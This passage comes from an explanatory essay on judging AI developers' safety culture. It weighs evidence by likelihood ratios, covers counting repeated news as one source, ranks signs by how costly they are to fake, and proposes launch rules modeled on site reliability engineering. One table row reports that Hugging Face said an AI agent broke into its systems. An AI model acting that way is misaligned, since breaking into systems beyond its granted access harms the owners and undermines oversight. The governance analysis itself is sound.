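| The newspaper report, if it is independent | 0.86 × 1.5 = 1.29 | 56% |
| The newspaper report, if it only repeats the tester | 0.86 × 1 = 0.86 | 46% |

The result depends on where the newspaper got its story. If the reporter compared the testing periods in several system cards, the report is new evidence and the chance rises to 56%. If the reporter spoke only to the same tester, the outsider has heard one account twice and the chance should stay at 46%. If the reporter spoke to the tester and checked one system card, the chance would be somewhere in between.

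Counting reports from the same source as independent evidence can quickly produce a large error. Many outlets covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, drawing mostly on his own posts and interviews. If a reader treated five of these articles as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a 30% suspicion would rise to 76%. Counting the resignation once would raise it to only 39%.

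Ratios of 1.5 and 2 are about as high as the evidence from other industries supports. A correlation of 0.3 gives a 60% chance of landing in the same half on both measures, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5 (60 ÷ 40). A ratio of 2 would need a correlation of 0.5, and no part of the nuclear survey correlated that strongly with any measure of performance. A single dramatic event, such as proof that executives ordered staff to hide a test result, can deserve a much higher ratio, but most of what the public sees is weaker evidence than that.

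The same method works for reassuring signs. If a sign is half as likely at an eroding company as at one that isn't eroding, seeing it halves the odds of erosion. In the example, it would lower the chance from 56% to 39%.

### Which signs deserve weight

A sign has a high likelihood ratio if a company with a poor safety culture would seldom produce it, usually because the company would have to give up too much. It also helps if someone independent can check the sign, because otherwise the company might only be claiming to have made that sacrifice. The sign should also come from a different source than the evidence an outsider already has.

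| Sign | Would it be costly to fake? | Who could check it? | What else relies on the same source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, if the model was otherwise ready to sell | Anyone can see that it isn't on sale; only insiders know why | Most coverage, which follows one newspaper report |
| Zico Kolter testifies that his committee twice requested a delay | Yes, because lying under oath is a crime | Staff who worked on the models | Any article about his testimony |
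| METR describes how OpenAI's agents behaved | Yes, because OpenAI would have had to alter a large set of transcripts | METR, within the agreed scope | OpenAI's own report, in part |
| Hugging Face says that an AI agent broke in | OpenAI couldn't have written it | Hugging Face, from its own logs | Little that OpenAI published first |
| A framework gets a high mark | No | Anyone can check the wording, but not whether staff follow it | Other scorecards that use the same document |
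| Executives and staff sign a joint letter | No | The people named | Every report about the letter |

No row in the table is perfect, but an outsider can learn more from Kolter's testimony and METR's report together than from ten articles about the letter, because the testimony and the report could each have contradicted OpenAI in a different way.

Where specialists choose to work may also deserve more attention than it gets. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts can pick their employer and do move based on how serious they think a company is about safety. Journalists mostly cover departures. But when a respected safety researcher speaks privately to people at a developer and then takes a pay cut to join, that is a sign the company couldn't easily fake. The sign is weaker if the job came with a large pay rise.

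Developers could also create better signs by making their own rules harder to ignore. Kroll and colleagues suggest site reliability engineering as a model, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Engineers and executives agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service fails more than that, new features have to wait. Executives can often overrule the engineers, but the company deliberately makes this difficult, and someone afterwards has to write an analysis of what happened.

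An AI developer could adopt the same rule for launches with unfinished safety tests, and let an embedded evaluator publish how many times executives overruled it. The comparison is limited because an internet company quickly loses money and customers when its service is down, so its leaders have their own reasons to keep the rule. Kroll and colleagues conclude that outside forces such as regulation must make the rule binding when safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company.
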